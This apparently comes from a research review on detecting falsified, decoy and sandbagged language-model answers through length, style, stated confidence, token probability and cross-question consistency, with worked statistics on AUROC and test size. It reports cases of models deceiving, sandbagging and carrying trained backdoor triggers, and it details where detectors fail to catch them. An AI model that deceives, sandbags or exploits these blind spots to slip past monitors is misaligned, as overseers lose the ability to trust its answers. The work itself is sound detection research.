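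The same formula works for flawed and sound answers, so one can apply it to the AUROC of 0.557 in the *Fool's Gold* audit. If the audit's labels were as unreliable as the expert's check of the AI judge suggests, *p*₁ − *p*₀ would be 0.453 (0.857 − 0.404), and the true AUROC would be about 0.63. But the judge's mistakes may well depend on wording. If it tends to pass answers that sound professional, a classifier can learn to predict its verdicts from that wording, and the measured AUROC could be too high. A second set of labels, from people or from a very different judge, is the best check.

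### Training and scoring the detector

Before looking at the test answers, the researcher should write down which features the detector will use, which detector is the main one, and how to set the threshold for flagging an answer. Someone who tries 20 useless, independent features, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" tell (1 − 0.95²⁰). The best of several detectors will likewise tend to look better than it is. Russinovich preregistered his classifier study for the *Fool's Gold* audit.

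Any tuning needs data separate from the main test. Cooney and colleagues set aside another 3,000 answers for this, with different trivia questions and instructions. The threshold needs as much care as the features. When they repeated an earlier study of a lie-detecting probe, they found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. The original study had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers, but with the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%.

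The researcher then splits the answers into training and test sets, and all answers to the same prompt must go in the same set. Suppose a prompt asks for a bread recipe, and every falsified answer sets the oven to 120°C. If some of these answers are in the training set, the detector can learn to associate 120 with "falsified" and recognise the rest in the test set, but this won't help it detect falsified answers about paint. A detector can also learn that the model falsifies answers about bread more often than answers about paint, unless each prompt contributes equal numbers of falsified and genuine answers.

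When a researcher has few answers, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five sets, trains the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each set has been the test set once.

It also helps to calculate the AUROC within each prompt and average the results. An ordinary AUROC compares every falsified answer with every genuine one, and almost all of those pairs come from different prompts. With 400 prompts and one answer of each kind per prompt, only 400 of the 160,000 pairs share a prompt. Someone choosing among several answers to one question needs same-prompt comparisons, and the two AUROCs can differ widely. Russinovich's probes on activations reached 0.969 at identifying flawed answers overall, but probes for decoys within a single prompt reached only 0.530.

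Every detector should then be compared with one that uses only length. If falsified answers are longer than genuine ones, they will also contain more adjectives, commas and hedges, so a detector built on hedging may only be measuring length. To check, the researcher trains one detector on length alone and another on length plus the remaining features, and compares them on the same test answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, did something similar for honest errors and found that their measure of hedging added nothing beyond length. A length difference that remains after the other controls is still a surface signal, and the comparison only shows whether the detector has found anything besides length.

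Every result needs a confidence interval that accounts for answers sharing a prompt. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, draws prompts at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the test contains. Each time a prompt is drawn, all its answers are included. The AUROC is then recalculated, and the process is repeated thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. Russinovich used 10,000 repetitions for his main results and noted that intervals based on individual answers would have been too narrow.

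### How many answers a test needs

A weak tell takes a surprisingly large test to find. With *n* independent answers in each group there are *n*² falsified–genuine pairs to compare, but these overlap heavily, because every answer appears in *n* of them. When the detector is only guessing, the standard error of the AUROC, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

SE = √[(2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²)] ≈ √[1 / (6*n*)]

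The approximation also works well when the true value is only slightly above 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to get there four times out of five. For an AUROC of 0.557 this gives

*n* = 2.8² / (6 × 0.057²) ≈ 400

The test therefore needs about 400 independent falsified answers and 400 independent genuine ones, besides any that serve only for training.

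| True AUROC | Independent answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | about 3,300 |
| 0.55 | about 520 |
| 0.557 | about 400 |
| 0.60 | about 130 |
| 0.70 | about 33 |

Some published tests are much smaller. The AI Security Institute's hacking exercises produced only 17 sandbagged transcripts. Even with unlimited genuine transcripts for comparison, 17 falsified ones give a standard error of about 0.07, so the test would usually miss any AUROC below about 0.64. The institute's monitor had an AUROC of 0.74, high enough to detect, but the test would probably have missed a signal as weak as the one in *Fool's Gold*.

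The test needs more answers when several share a prompt, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and each adds less information. The required number grows roughly by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's scores for answers to the same prompt. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so the test needs about 1,240 answers in each group, from 155 prompts. Using the same prompts for both groups offsets some of this increase, because a topic that raises the scores will raise them in both groups.

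Repeated answers to the same prompts can make an estimate much less certain. If the 6,272 answers in Russinovich's audit had been independent and evenly split, the 95% interval would have extended about 0.014 on either side of the estimate. The interval he reported extends about 0.037, as expected from roughly 960 independent answers. An uneven split between flawed and sound answers may explain part of the gap, but repeated answers to the same prompts probably explain much of it. A researcher with a fixed budget should usually add more prompts before adding more answers per prompt.

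### When the detector finds nothing

If a test finds no significant difference between falsified and genuine answers, it can mean that there is no difference or that the test was too small to detect one. With a true AUROC of 0.557, a test of 50 falsified and 50 genuine answers would find a significant difference only about 17% of the time.

An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a signal large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the smallest AUROC that would matter in practice. The usual method is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". With a margin of 0.60, one test checks whether the data reject an AUROC of 0.60 or more, and the other checks whether they reject an AUROC of 0.40 or less. (A detector at 0.40 would be as useful as one at 0.60, because its user could reverse its predictions.) If both tests reject at the 5% level, the detector is equivalent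 to guessing within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.40 and 0.60.

The table shows how to read some possible results with this margin.

| 90% interval for the AUROC | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.47 to 0.54 | No sign of a difference, and the test rules out a useful one |
| 0.52 to 0.58 | A real difference, but too weak to matter |
| 0.62 to 0.71 | A real difference, and large enough to matter |
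| 0.45 to 0.66 | The test was too small to tell |

A result can therefore be statistically significant and still count as equivalent to guessing. In the on-device study, Pandey and colleagues chose 0.60 as the minimum for a filter to be even marginally useful. Their classifier's 95% interval, 0.525 to 0.571, excludes 0.5 but is entirely below 0.60.

If the detector does no better than random, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about 140 independent answers in each group for an AUROC margin of 0.60, and about 570 for a margin of 0.55. Unreliable labels make equivalence too easy to establish, because they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. If *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 0.5, a true AUROC of 0.60 will be measured as 0.55, so the margin has to shrink from 0.60 to 0.55.

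A margin on the AUROC can also miss a rare but reliable sign, such as a phrase that appears in 15% of genuine answers and in no falsified ones. That phrase alone would give an AUROC of only 0.575, which is below 0.60. The researcher should therefore also check the answers that the detector considers most likely to be genuine, perhaps the top 5%, and report how many of them are genuine. The researcher should set a limit for this number in advance too.

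A finding of equivalence also applies only to the detector and features tested. The embedding detector failed on answers from a single model, but the consistency check in *Same Question, Different Lies* still detected some signal where other methods that use only a model's outputs failed. As a precaution, the researcher can add a harmless phrase to 15% of the falsified answers in a copy of the data and rerun the whole procedure. If the detector misses the phrase, its failure to find a signal in the original answers is little evidence that they lack one.

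The test result applies only to the version of the model that wrote the answers. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a text audit that succeeds against one fixed falsifier may fail against a retrained one. A test report should therefore identify the exact model version, and anyone who retrains the model needs to collect fresh answers and repeat the test.

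## Do length and wording distinguish falsified answers from genuine ones?

Length and style gave only a weak signal in the most direct test of decoy answers so far, a four-layer audit that Russinovich ran on his own decoy-trained models. The training examples for those models had to match genuine answers in length, tone and directness.

Russinovich checked the decoys against a registered list of known tells as he wrote them, and none remained in the finished collections. Because models trained on clean data can still write answers with tells, he also applied flags to the trained models' answers. Using these flags to choose among answers without verified labels gave a gain of between 0.0005 and 0.023, depending on the model, which was below the limit of 0.05 he had set in advance. He also checked for vagueness, since a reader would probably notice an answer that failed because it never committed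 to anything specific. He found that the fatal flaws came from confident false statements rather than vagueness.

Those checks test for particular faults. The remaining layer, Russinovich's preregistered study of 6,272 answers, could in principle find a sign of falsification that nobody had thought of. He tested all the classifiers on prompts that were not in their training data. The best one had an AUROC of 0.557 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.593), and its signal came from length and style. A classifier that used semantic embeddings reached 0.529, which he calls null.

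### How weak is 0.557?

If the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed answers and one for sound ones, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.557 gives a *d* of about 0.2. Suppose answers averaged 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, and length was the whole signal. The flawed answers would then differ from the sound ones by about 20 words on average, which no reader would notice. Russinovich does not report which group was longer.

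The interval for the best classifier excludes 0.5, so the difference is probably real. He gives no interval for the embeddings, but one of the same width would run from about 0.49 to 0.57. "Null" therefore means only that the embeddings did not clearly beat guessing. They may still have carried some signal, possibly as much as length and style did, or more.

The audit was also only an approximate comparison of decoys with genuine answers. Its labels separate answers with a fatal flaw from answers without one, and only 34 of the 6,272 answers were correct in every critical element. So the classifier mostly learned to tell badly wrong answers from less badly wrong ones. Comparing decoys with fully correct answers might give a stronger or weaker signal, but 34 correct answers are too few to find out. With so few, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a test would usually fail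 to distinguish a true AUROC below about 0.60 from chance.

The labelling rule may have produced some of the length difference. The AI judge checks three to seven critical elements in each answer and scores the answer by its weakest one. If each element independently had a 10% chance of being fatally wrong, an answer with three elements would be flawed 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and an answer with seven would be flawed 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). Longer procedures tend to have more elements, so flawed answers would be longer on average even if the model wrote false elements in the same style as true ones. Length would still help someone avoid flawed answers, but this difference would not be evidence of intent.

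Russinovich designed the defence he was auditing, which gave him an interest in finding little. But he registered the classifier study in advance and published results that count against the defence. In one, choosing answers with the best classifier gained slightly more than his 0.05 limit, though he sets this aside because the attacker he has in mind has no labels. He withholds the answers because they contain hazardous material, so outsiders can recompute his statistics from the released scores but can't search the text for a tell he missed.

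### A word-counting classifier did much better

*Fool's Gold* reports a much stronger text result among its limitations. On the decoy-trained Qwen3-14B, a classifier that counts words and short runs of words identified flawed answers with an AUROC of 0.927, given plenty of labels. In terms of the bell curves, the two groups are about two standard deviations apart instead of a fifth of one. Detection on models without the decoy training reached at most 0.66, so Russinovich concludes that the defence itself made flawed answers easier to recognise.

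He does not explain why this classifier did so much better than those in the audit. It may have done so by recognising the subject of the question. Suppose nine questions in ten are about bread and the rest are about soup, and a model falsifies 98% of its bread answers but only 18% of its soup answers. A detector that only checks whether an answer mentions flour would have an AUROC of 0.90, although it couldn't tell a false bread recipe from a true one. The near-chance result of 0.530 for probes that looked for decoys within a single prompt fits this explanation.

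If subject alone separated the groups, the audit's embeddings should have scored far above 0.529, because embeddings usually represent a text's subject well. The two tests may have used answers from different models. They may also have divided the answers differently, since Russinovich states that he kept prompts separate in the audit but does not say so for the word-counting classifier. If answers to one prompt appeared in both training and test sets, the classifier could have memorised their shared false value. To check these possibilities, someone would have to hold out whole prompts, run the word-counting classifier on the audit's answers, and report its AUROC within each prompt.

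The 0.557 figure is the best result from one set of classifiers under a strict test, so it does not yet establish a limit on how well these decoys can be detected from text. With enough labels, a classifier using word counts separated flawed from sound answers very well on the model that falsified most often, though it is unclear which differences the classifier relied on.

### Style reveals the writer better than the lie

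The audit's weak result has a precedent from before chatbots. People have long used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to identify authors and look for signs of deception in human writing. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) asked whether stylometry could also catch falsehoods written by language models. They used a detector built on Grover, a model designed to write and detect fake news.

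After training on examples, the detector was about 95% accurate at picking out news articles that a model had extended, even when the model had added only one sentence.

Telling true answers from false ones was much harder. The researchers had Grover answer questions about CNN articles and sorted its answers into true and false by hand. The detector told them apart with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. When the researchers replaced Grover's true answers with human-written ones, so that the detector only had to tell human writing from machine writing, accuracy rose to 83%.

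Length accounted for some of the full detector's 71% accuracy. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to be false, and a classifier using only length reached 56%. The weakest-element rule may have had the same effect in the decoy audit. On false answers of up to ten words, the full detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

Schuster and colleagues also falsified *New York Times* articles by adding and removing words such as "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving the rest of its wording unchanged. They removed as many negations as they added, so that a detector couldn't identify the falsified articles by counting negations. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and 65% with six or ten changes.

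Their explanation is that people write differently when they lie, while a language model writes in the same style whether the content is true or false. The experiments support only part of this. Grover's false answers were unintended errors, which the researchers imagined a malicious user picking out and publishing. The negations were deliberate falsehoods, but a program inserted them into text that people had written. The study therefore shows that false content need not change a text's style, but it did not test whether a model's style changes when it has been told or trained to deceive.

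### Honest errors: one model with almost no tell

If honest errors already differ from correct answers in length, a similar difference in decoys is no sign of intent.

Pandey and colleagues looked for surface differences between correct and wrong answers from the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, 858 of them correct and 2,161 wrong. For each answer they measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and specificity.

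They compared the features one at a time with a statistic called Cliff's δ. This is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher on the feature than a random correct one, minus the chance that it scores lower. It converts directly to an AUROC:

AUROC = (1 + δ)/2

The largest absolute δ for any feature was 0.052, so the best single feature would have an AUROC of about 0.526. A simple classifier using all 15 features reached 0.548, and a more flexible one that could also learn combinations of features reached 0.566. Both classifiers were equivalent to guessing under the researchers' margin of 0.60.

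The tests that gave 0.548 for honest errors and 0.557 for decoys differ too much to show that deliberate falsehood adds nothing to the signal. Apple's model gave short answers to factual questions, which leave little room for style, while Russinovich's models wrote whole procedures. The comparison suggests only that a weak signal like the one in the decoy audit can arise without deception.

The result also depends on the model. With the same method, the classifier scored 0.542 for Google's Gemma, 0.591 for Meta's Llama and a modest 0.641 for Ministral, all models of similar size. The researchers write that the errors of Apple's model were the hardest to detect, but by their figures Gemma's were very slightly harder.

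When Apple's model answered freely, how well length predicted mistakes depended on the task. Length had an AUROC of 0.513 on trivia questions, about the same as guessing, and 0.680 on school maths problems. This is probably because harder maths problems lead to both more working and more mistakes, while trivia answers involve no working.

Length also accounts for the apparent signal from hedging on the maths problems. How often the model hedged relative to how often it checked its work distinguished falsified answers from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.590. This fell to 0.502 once the researchers removed the part that could be predicted from length.

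### Honest errors: wrong answers that ran longer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a much stronger length effect. The paper re-evaluates hallucination detection methods on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and varied more in length.

The paper uses this to build three very simple detectors: the length of one answer, the average length of several answers to the same question, and how much those lengths vary. The table compares them with more elaborate methods. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, Eigenscore measures how consistent the model's internal activations are, and perplexity is based on token probabilities. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three sets of questions.

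| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

For Mistral, length separates falsified answers from genuine ones almost as well as the best method. For Llama, it is further behind perplexity but still does better than one would expect of a word count. Some of the elaborate methods may work partly because they track length, since Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

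The paper offers two explanations. After a false statement, a model may add detail to keep its answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to more mistakes, each of which adds words.

Refusals may explain at least part of the effect, because the labels counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the correct answer is one word, while "I'm sorry, but I don't have enough information to answer that" is eleven. A detector that flags long answers would catch such refusals without recognising any false statements. The paper does not report length AUROCs with refusals left out, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

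Labels can also create a length effect by themselves. Many earlier studies had marked answers with ROUGE, which scores how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Long answers score badly on it, and Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the usual threshold, whether or not they were correct. *The Illusion of Progress* demonstrates the problem by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which raised the measured AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing any facts. The figures in the table avoid this particular fault because they use an AI judge's labels.

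Both this paper and the on-device study used TriviaQA, a standard collection of trivia questions. The length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.640 for Llama and 0.729 for Mistral, compared with 0.513 for Apple's model. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the labels, and a result from one setting does not reliably predict the result in another.

### When falsifying changes how the answer is made

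Falsified answers are much easier to spot when a model falsifies them crudely. For example, when a prompt tells Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to underperform on school maths problems, its most common tactic is to skip the reasoning and write only a guess, even though the prompt also asks it to reason step by step. It rarely does this under a normal prompt, so a very short answer is a strong hint that the model falsified it.

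The same model also occasionally writes a convincing solution with one mistake in it, which is harder to do, for instance by treating something that happens once a century as if it happened every year. Such an answer is about as long as a genuine one, and a detector that checks for missing reasoning would classify it as genuine.

Conversations give a model more ways to behave differently when it deceives. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game in which a player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account. One agent is told to tell the truth, and the other is allowed to lie. In 415 completed games, played in Italian, the deceptive agent was less helpful, gave shorter answers and hedged more than the truthful one. A simple rule based on these differences identified the deceptive agent 75.6%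 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The rule chooses between one deceptive and one truthful agent, so its 75.6% accuracy is roughly like an AUROC of 0.76. That is not directly comparable with the 0.557 for decoys, because the rule used a whole conversation. The agents' stories also differed: in the email case, the deceptive agent had sent the message, while the truthful one had been doing routine checks. A guilty character has more to conceal, so part of the difference may come from the role rather than from lying.

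In both cases the model had a reason to do less when it lied, since it could leave out the working or withhold a fact that an honest answer would include. Russinovich wrote his specification to prevent such shortcuts, which is probably the main reason his audit found so little difference in length and style. If so, a decoy system with a looser specification should show larger differences, though nobody appears to have compared a strict specification with a loose one on the same model.

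### Why the length difference changes direction

Wrong answers can be longer for several reasons. Hard questions require more working and also produce more errors, and an answer with more statements has more chances to contain a false one. A model may also elaborate to support something it has made up. But falsified answers can also be shorter, mainly because the model skips reasoning or withholds detail. The observed difference in length combines these effects, and their balance varies with the task, the model and the instructions.

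A rule that works in one setting can therefore do worse than guessing in another. Treating longer answers as more suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.693 on Mistral's honest errors. If falsified answers were shorter than genuine ones by a similar margin, the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.307, and anyone using it would trust the falsified answers more than the genuine ones.

The two directions can also hide each other. If half of the wrong answers in a test were honest errors that ran long and the other half were falsified answers that ran short, the rule's overall AUROC would be

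0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.307 = 0.5

A researcher who reported only this figure would wrongly conclude that length carried no information, when it was informative about both kinds of wrong answer. Plotting the lengths in each group would avoid this mistake, as would using a detector that can flag both unusually short and unusually long answers. If the test includes both honest and deliberate errors, the researcher should also report a separate AUROC for each.

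## Does the model's confidence or consistency reveal a falsified answer?

Tone is a weak sign that an answer is falsified. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), student annotators rated how confident 231 model answers sounded on a ten-point scale. The answers they judged deceptive averaged 7.44 and the others 7.85. An observer can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be true, look at the probabilities it assigned to its words, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

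### How to measure confidence

Stated confidence is the estimate a model gives when asked how sure it is, so anyone who can chat with the model can obtain it. A model that can give the right height for Everest can often also recognise a wrong one, so it may rate its own falsified answer as unlikely to be true. But the estimate may not be informative. Apple's on-device model, for example, stated high confidence in thousands of wrong answers.

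Token probability requires either the model's weights or a provider that shows the probabilities. The usual measure is the length-normalised log-probability:

ℓ(*y*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer of *T* tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to a token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by *T* stops long answers from scoring lower just for their length. A falsified answer might score low because the model has to avoid the height it would normally write and choose among many wrong heights, each fairly unlikely.

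The average can hide a single false detail, though. Suppose a model gives a false number a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.9. In an answer of 20 tokens, the false number lowers ℓ from −0.105 to −0.215. In an answer of 400 tokens, it lowers ℓ only to −0.111, and ordinary differences in wording would easily change ℓ by more than that. Checking the critical token alone avoids this problem, but a person who doesn't know the subject may not know which token that is.

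Agreement is how similar a model's answers are when someone asks the same question several times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This takes more queries but no special access. With *k* answers, the average disagreement is

*D* = [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum runs over every pair of answers and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the two. The distance can be as simple as 0 for the same final answer and 1 for a different one. It can also be the cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, which is close to 0 when two texts are similar. A falsified answer might vary more because there are many ways to be wrong.

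Rewording a question tests a model's consistency better than repeating it. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. At zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time it is asked the same question in the same words, so disagreement can show up only when the wording changes.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Asad and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence in two ways after every answer. "Belief" is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, in the model's estimate, and "commitment" is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged. For each rating, the model picked one of ten categories, such as "almost certainly incorrect", which the researchers converted to a number from 0.05 to 0.95.

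They tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three sets of questions. MASK tests for lying under pressure, ThoughtCrime consists of ethical dilemmas with two options, and DeceptionBench puts the model in situations where deceiving someone would be advantageous. Two of the instructions asked for correct answers, one stated plainly and the other persuasively. Three others asked for a factually incorrect answer that was stated plainly, made to appear honest, or delivered with maximum certainty.

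When the models followed an instruction to deceive, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and question set. Commitment was higher and much easier to change. On ThoughtCrime, asking Qwen for maximum certainty raised its commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.08.

A model's low rating of its answer straight after an instruction to be incorrect may only reflect the instruction. To check this, the researchers showed each model its answer again in a fresh conversation, with the question but without the instruction. Average belief in the deceptive answers was still only 0.05 to 0.27, which is good evidence that the models could recognise most of these answers as wrong. The results for GLM were less clear. Its written ratings of its deceptive ThoughtCrime answers were about 0.2, but the probability it gave to the word "True" as a verdict on the same answers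 averaged 0.57 to 0.61.

Models also deceived without being told to. In one DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen had to write a product description that would make customers believe a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. It suggested describing the item's looks without naming a brand, and gave this answer a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05. A monitor, GPT-5-Nano, read each model's reasoning and answer and decided whether the answer was deceptive. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting the monitor's verdict from low confidence when the instructions had not asked for a false answer.

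| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Belief was the best signal in all four columns. GPT-OSS differed on DeceptionBench, where token probability reached 0.754 and belief only 0.600. Both figures are uncertain because the model gave so few deceptive answers. Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 from combining all five instructions, but they note that these figures partly measure which instruction the model received, because most of the deceptive answers came from instructions to be incorrect.

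The figures in the table have a similar weakness, because the deceptive and honest answers mostly came from different scenarios. A scenario about selling fakes may lower a model's belief rating whatever it answers. "Is this factually correct?" is also an odd question to ask about advertising advice. The labels are imperfect too. Human annotators agreed well with the monitor, but three other AI judges gave the same verdict on only 70–82% of a sample of 600 answers. A fairer test of whether belief ratings reveal falsified answers would compare falsified and genuine answers to the same factual questions.

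### Models trained to answer falsely

Asad and colleagues ran a test closer to this with backdoored models trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. The trigger was a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning time. Without it, the models answered almost every question correctly. Since they could give the right answers, their wrong answers to prompts with the trigger count as falsified. The models had no instruction to lie.

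Before looking at the confidence reports, the researchers decided to keep only those of the twelve combinations of model and trigger that had at least 90% accuracy without the trigger, at most 60% with it, and enough readable reports. Six qualified. The last column of the table gives the average token probability, first for correct answers without the trigger and then for false answers with it. This average uses the probabilities themselves rather than their logarithms, as ℓ does, and it covers the reasoning and confidence reports as well as the answer.

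| Model and trigger | False answers with trigger | Average belief in false answers | AUROC of low belief | Average token probability, correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, name | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.910 / 0.823 |
| Gemma-3-27B, time | 80.0% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.908 / 0.781 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 72.5% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.878 / 0.804 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, time | 96.5% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.858 / 0.789 |
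| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 59.5% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.864 / 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, name | 94.0% | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.890 / 0.896 |

In the first five combinations, low stated confidence identified the false answers with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85 across both belief and commitment. Token probability often did better, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. Both signals are far stronger than length and style, for which Russinovich found an AUROC of 0.557, and both appeared in models that had learned to give false answers through training.

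However, every false answer in this comparison came from a prompt with the trigger, and every correct one from a prompt without it. Some of the drop in confidence may therefore be a reaction to the trigger. Comparing correct and false answers within the triggered prompts would remove this confound. Gemma with the name trigger would be ideal for this, since it gave 103 correct answers and 97 false ones.

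In the sixth combination, Qwen with the name trigger, no signal did better than chance. The 95% interval for belief's AUROC runs from 0.48 to 0.58, so the test was large enough to rule out 0.60. On average, the model rated its false answers at 0.87 and its correct answers at 0.89.

More thorough training does not by itself explain the exception. Qwen with the name trigger gave false answers to 94% of the triggered questions, but Llama with the time trigger did so for 96.5%, and its belief reports were still informative. Qwen's belief reports can be informative too, since with the greeting trigger it had the highest AUROC for belief of all six. The name trigger may matter, because it also gave the weakest belief result for Gemma. However, this pattern comes from only two models, and Gemma's token probabilities still fell.

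Asad and colleagues suggest that models like this one behave as though they believe the false answers they were trained to give. The model may instead reason its way to the false answer and then give a belief rating that fits its reasoning. The backdoored models' reasoning usually treated the false answers as correct, and the monitor flagged only 11–25% of them as deceptive. Showing Qwen its false answers in a fresh conversation, without the woman's name that serves as the trigger, would help to decide between these explanations. If its belief then dropped, the false belief would depend on the trigger, and an observer could recover the signal by asking again without the name.

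### Asking the same question in different ways

An observer can restart a conversation with a model, and so can look for inconsistencies in ways that are impossible with a human suspect. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) described resetting and replaying a conversation as a way to catch lies.

Cross-Context Consistency (C³) turns this idea into a test for sandbagging. Lin and colleagues assume that a model without an ability makes the same mistake each time, while a model that is hiding the ability has to decide each time how to appear weak. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares the hiding model to an employee who pretends to struggle to avoid extra work, and whose mistakes are less consistent than those of a colleague who really is struggling.

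Suppose an evaluator asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The correct answer is 12:15. The table shows how three models that all get it wrong might answer three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Model that can't add times | Model feigning weakness | Model trained to give one false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive? | 11:75 | 12:45 | 12:45 |
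| A journey of 2 hours 35 minutes starts at 9:40. When does it end? | 11:75 | 11:15 | 12:45 |
| I'm catching the 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When do I get there? | 11:75 | 7:05 | 12:45 |

The model that can't add times adds the hours and minutes separately and never carries the extra hour. The feigning model first gives a time half an hour too late, then drops an hour, then subtracts instead of adding. If *d* is 0 when two times match and 1 when they differ, *D* is 0 for the model that can't add and 1 for the feigning model.

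The version of C³ that Lin and colleagues tested averages the cosine distances between embeddings of the answers. If the three distances for the feigning model were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.21, its score would be 0.17. The evaluator would flag the model if that score was above a threshold set in advance. The method needs no labelled examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, it retained some ability to detect sandbagging both in models told to sandbag and in models fine-tuned to do it.

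In their study of confounds, Lin and colleagues report that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging and falsely flagged 5% of honest cases. The embedding detector caught 2% of sandbagging on answers from a single model. If the scores for sandbagged and honest cases form two bell curves of equal width, C³'s result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. But if only 1% of cases were sandbagged, about seven in eight of its flags would be false alarms. Lin and colleagues describe the problem as still open.

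The argument's weakest point is its assumption that honest ignorance is consistent. That is plausible for a misunderstanding, such as not knowing how to carry an hour. But a model that has never learned someone's birthday may guess a different date each time, and so look as if it were feigning. Semantic entropy, one of the better hallucination detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*, depends on this tendency of honest errors to vary. A separate method, also called C3, treats stability as a sign that an answer is well supported. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports that this method tracked correctness across six benchmarks and 16 models, which again suggests that answers a model gets wrong tend to be less stable.

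Whether C³ works on a given test therefore probably depends on why honest models fail it. An evaluator could estimate the risk of false alarms by including questions the model cannot answer, such as when an invented person was born. If the model's answers to these questions vary as much as its answers on the real test, inconsistency is weak evidence of sandbagging.

Rewording can also change whether a question looks like a test. *Playing Dumb*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes biosecurity questions written both as formal exam questions and as casual user messages. Frontier models told to sandbag differed in accuracy by more than 50% between the two forms. An evaluator needs an answer key to measure this gap, but a large gap is harder to attribute to guessing than varied wrong answers, because a model that lacks the knowledge should do badly on both forms.

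Some sandbagging is inconsistent on individual questions but very regular overall. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to underperform on 2,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions. The model chose option E for 51% of them. After Cacioli reordered the options, it still chose E for 50%, although the contents of E had changed. When the correct answer was at E, the model scored 72% despite the instruction to underperform, far above the 38% it scored when answering honestly.

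The same model answered individual questions inconsistently. In a further test, Cacioli randomly sampled five answers to each question, and on average only 47% of them matched the most common choice. Cacioli did not repeat this test with honest instructions, so some of the variation may be normal for the model. The preference for E is a clearer sign of falsification, but it is visible only across many questions. It may also be specific to this model, because the other two that Cacioli tested barely complied with the instruction to underperform.

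### When a false answer is both confident and consistent

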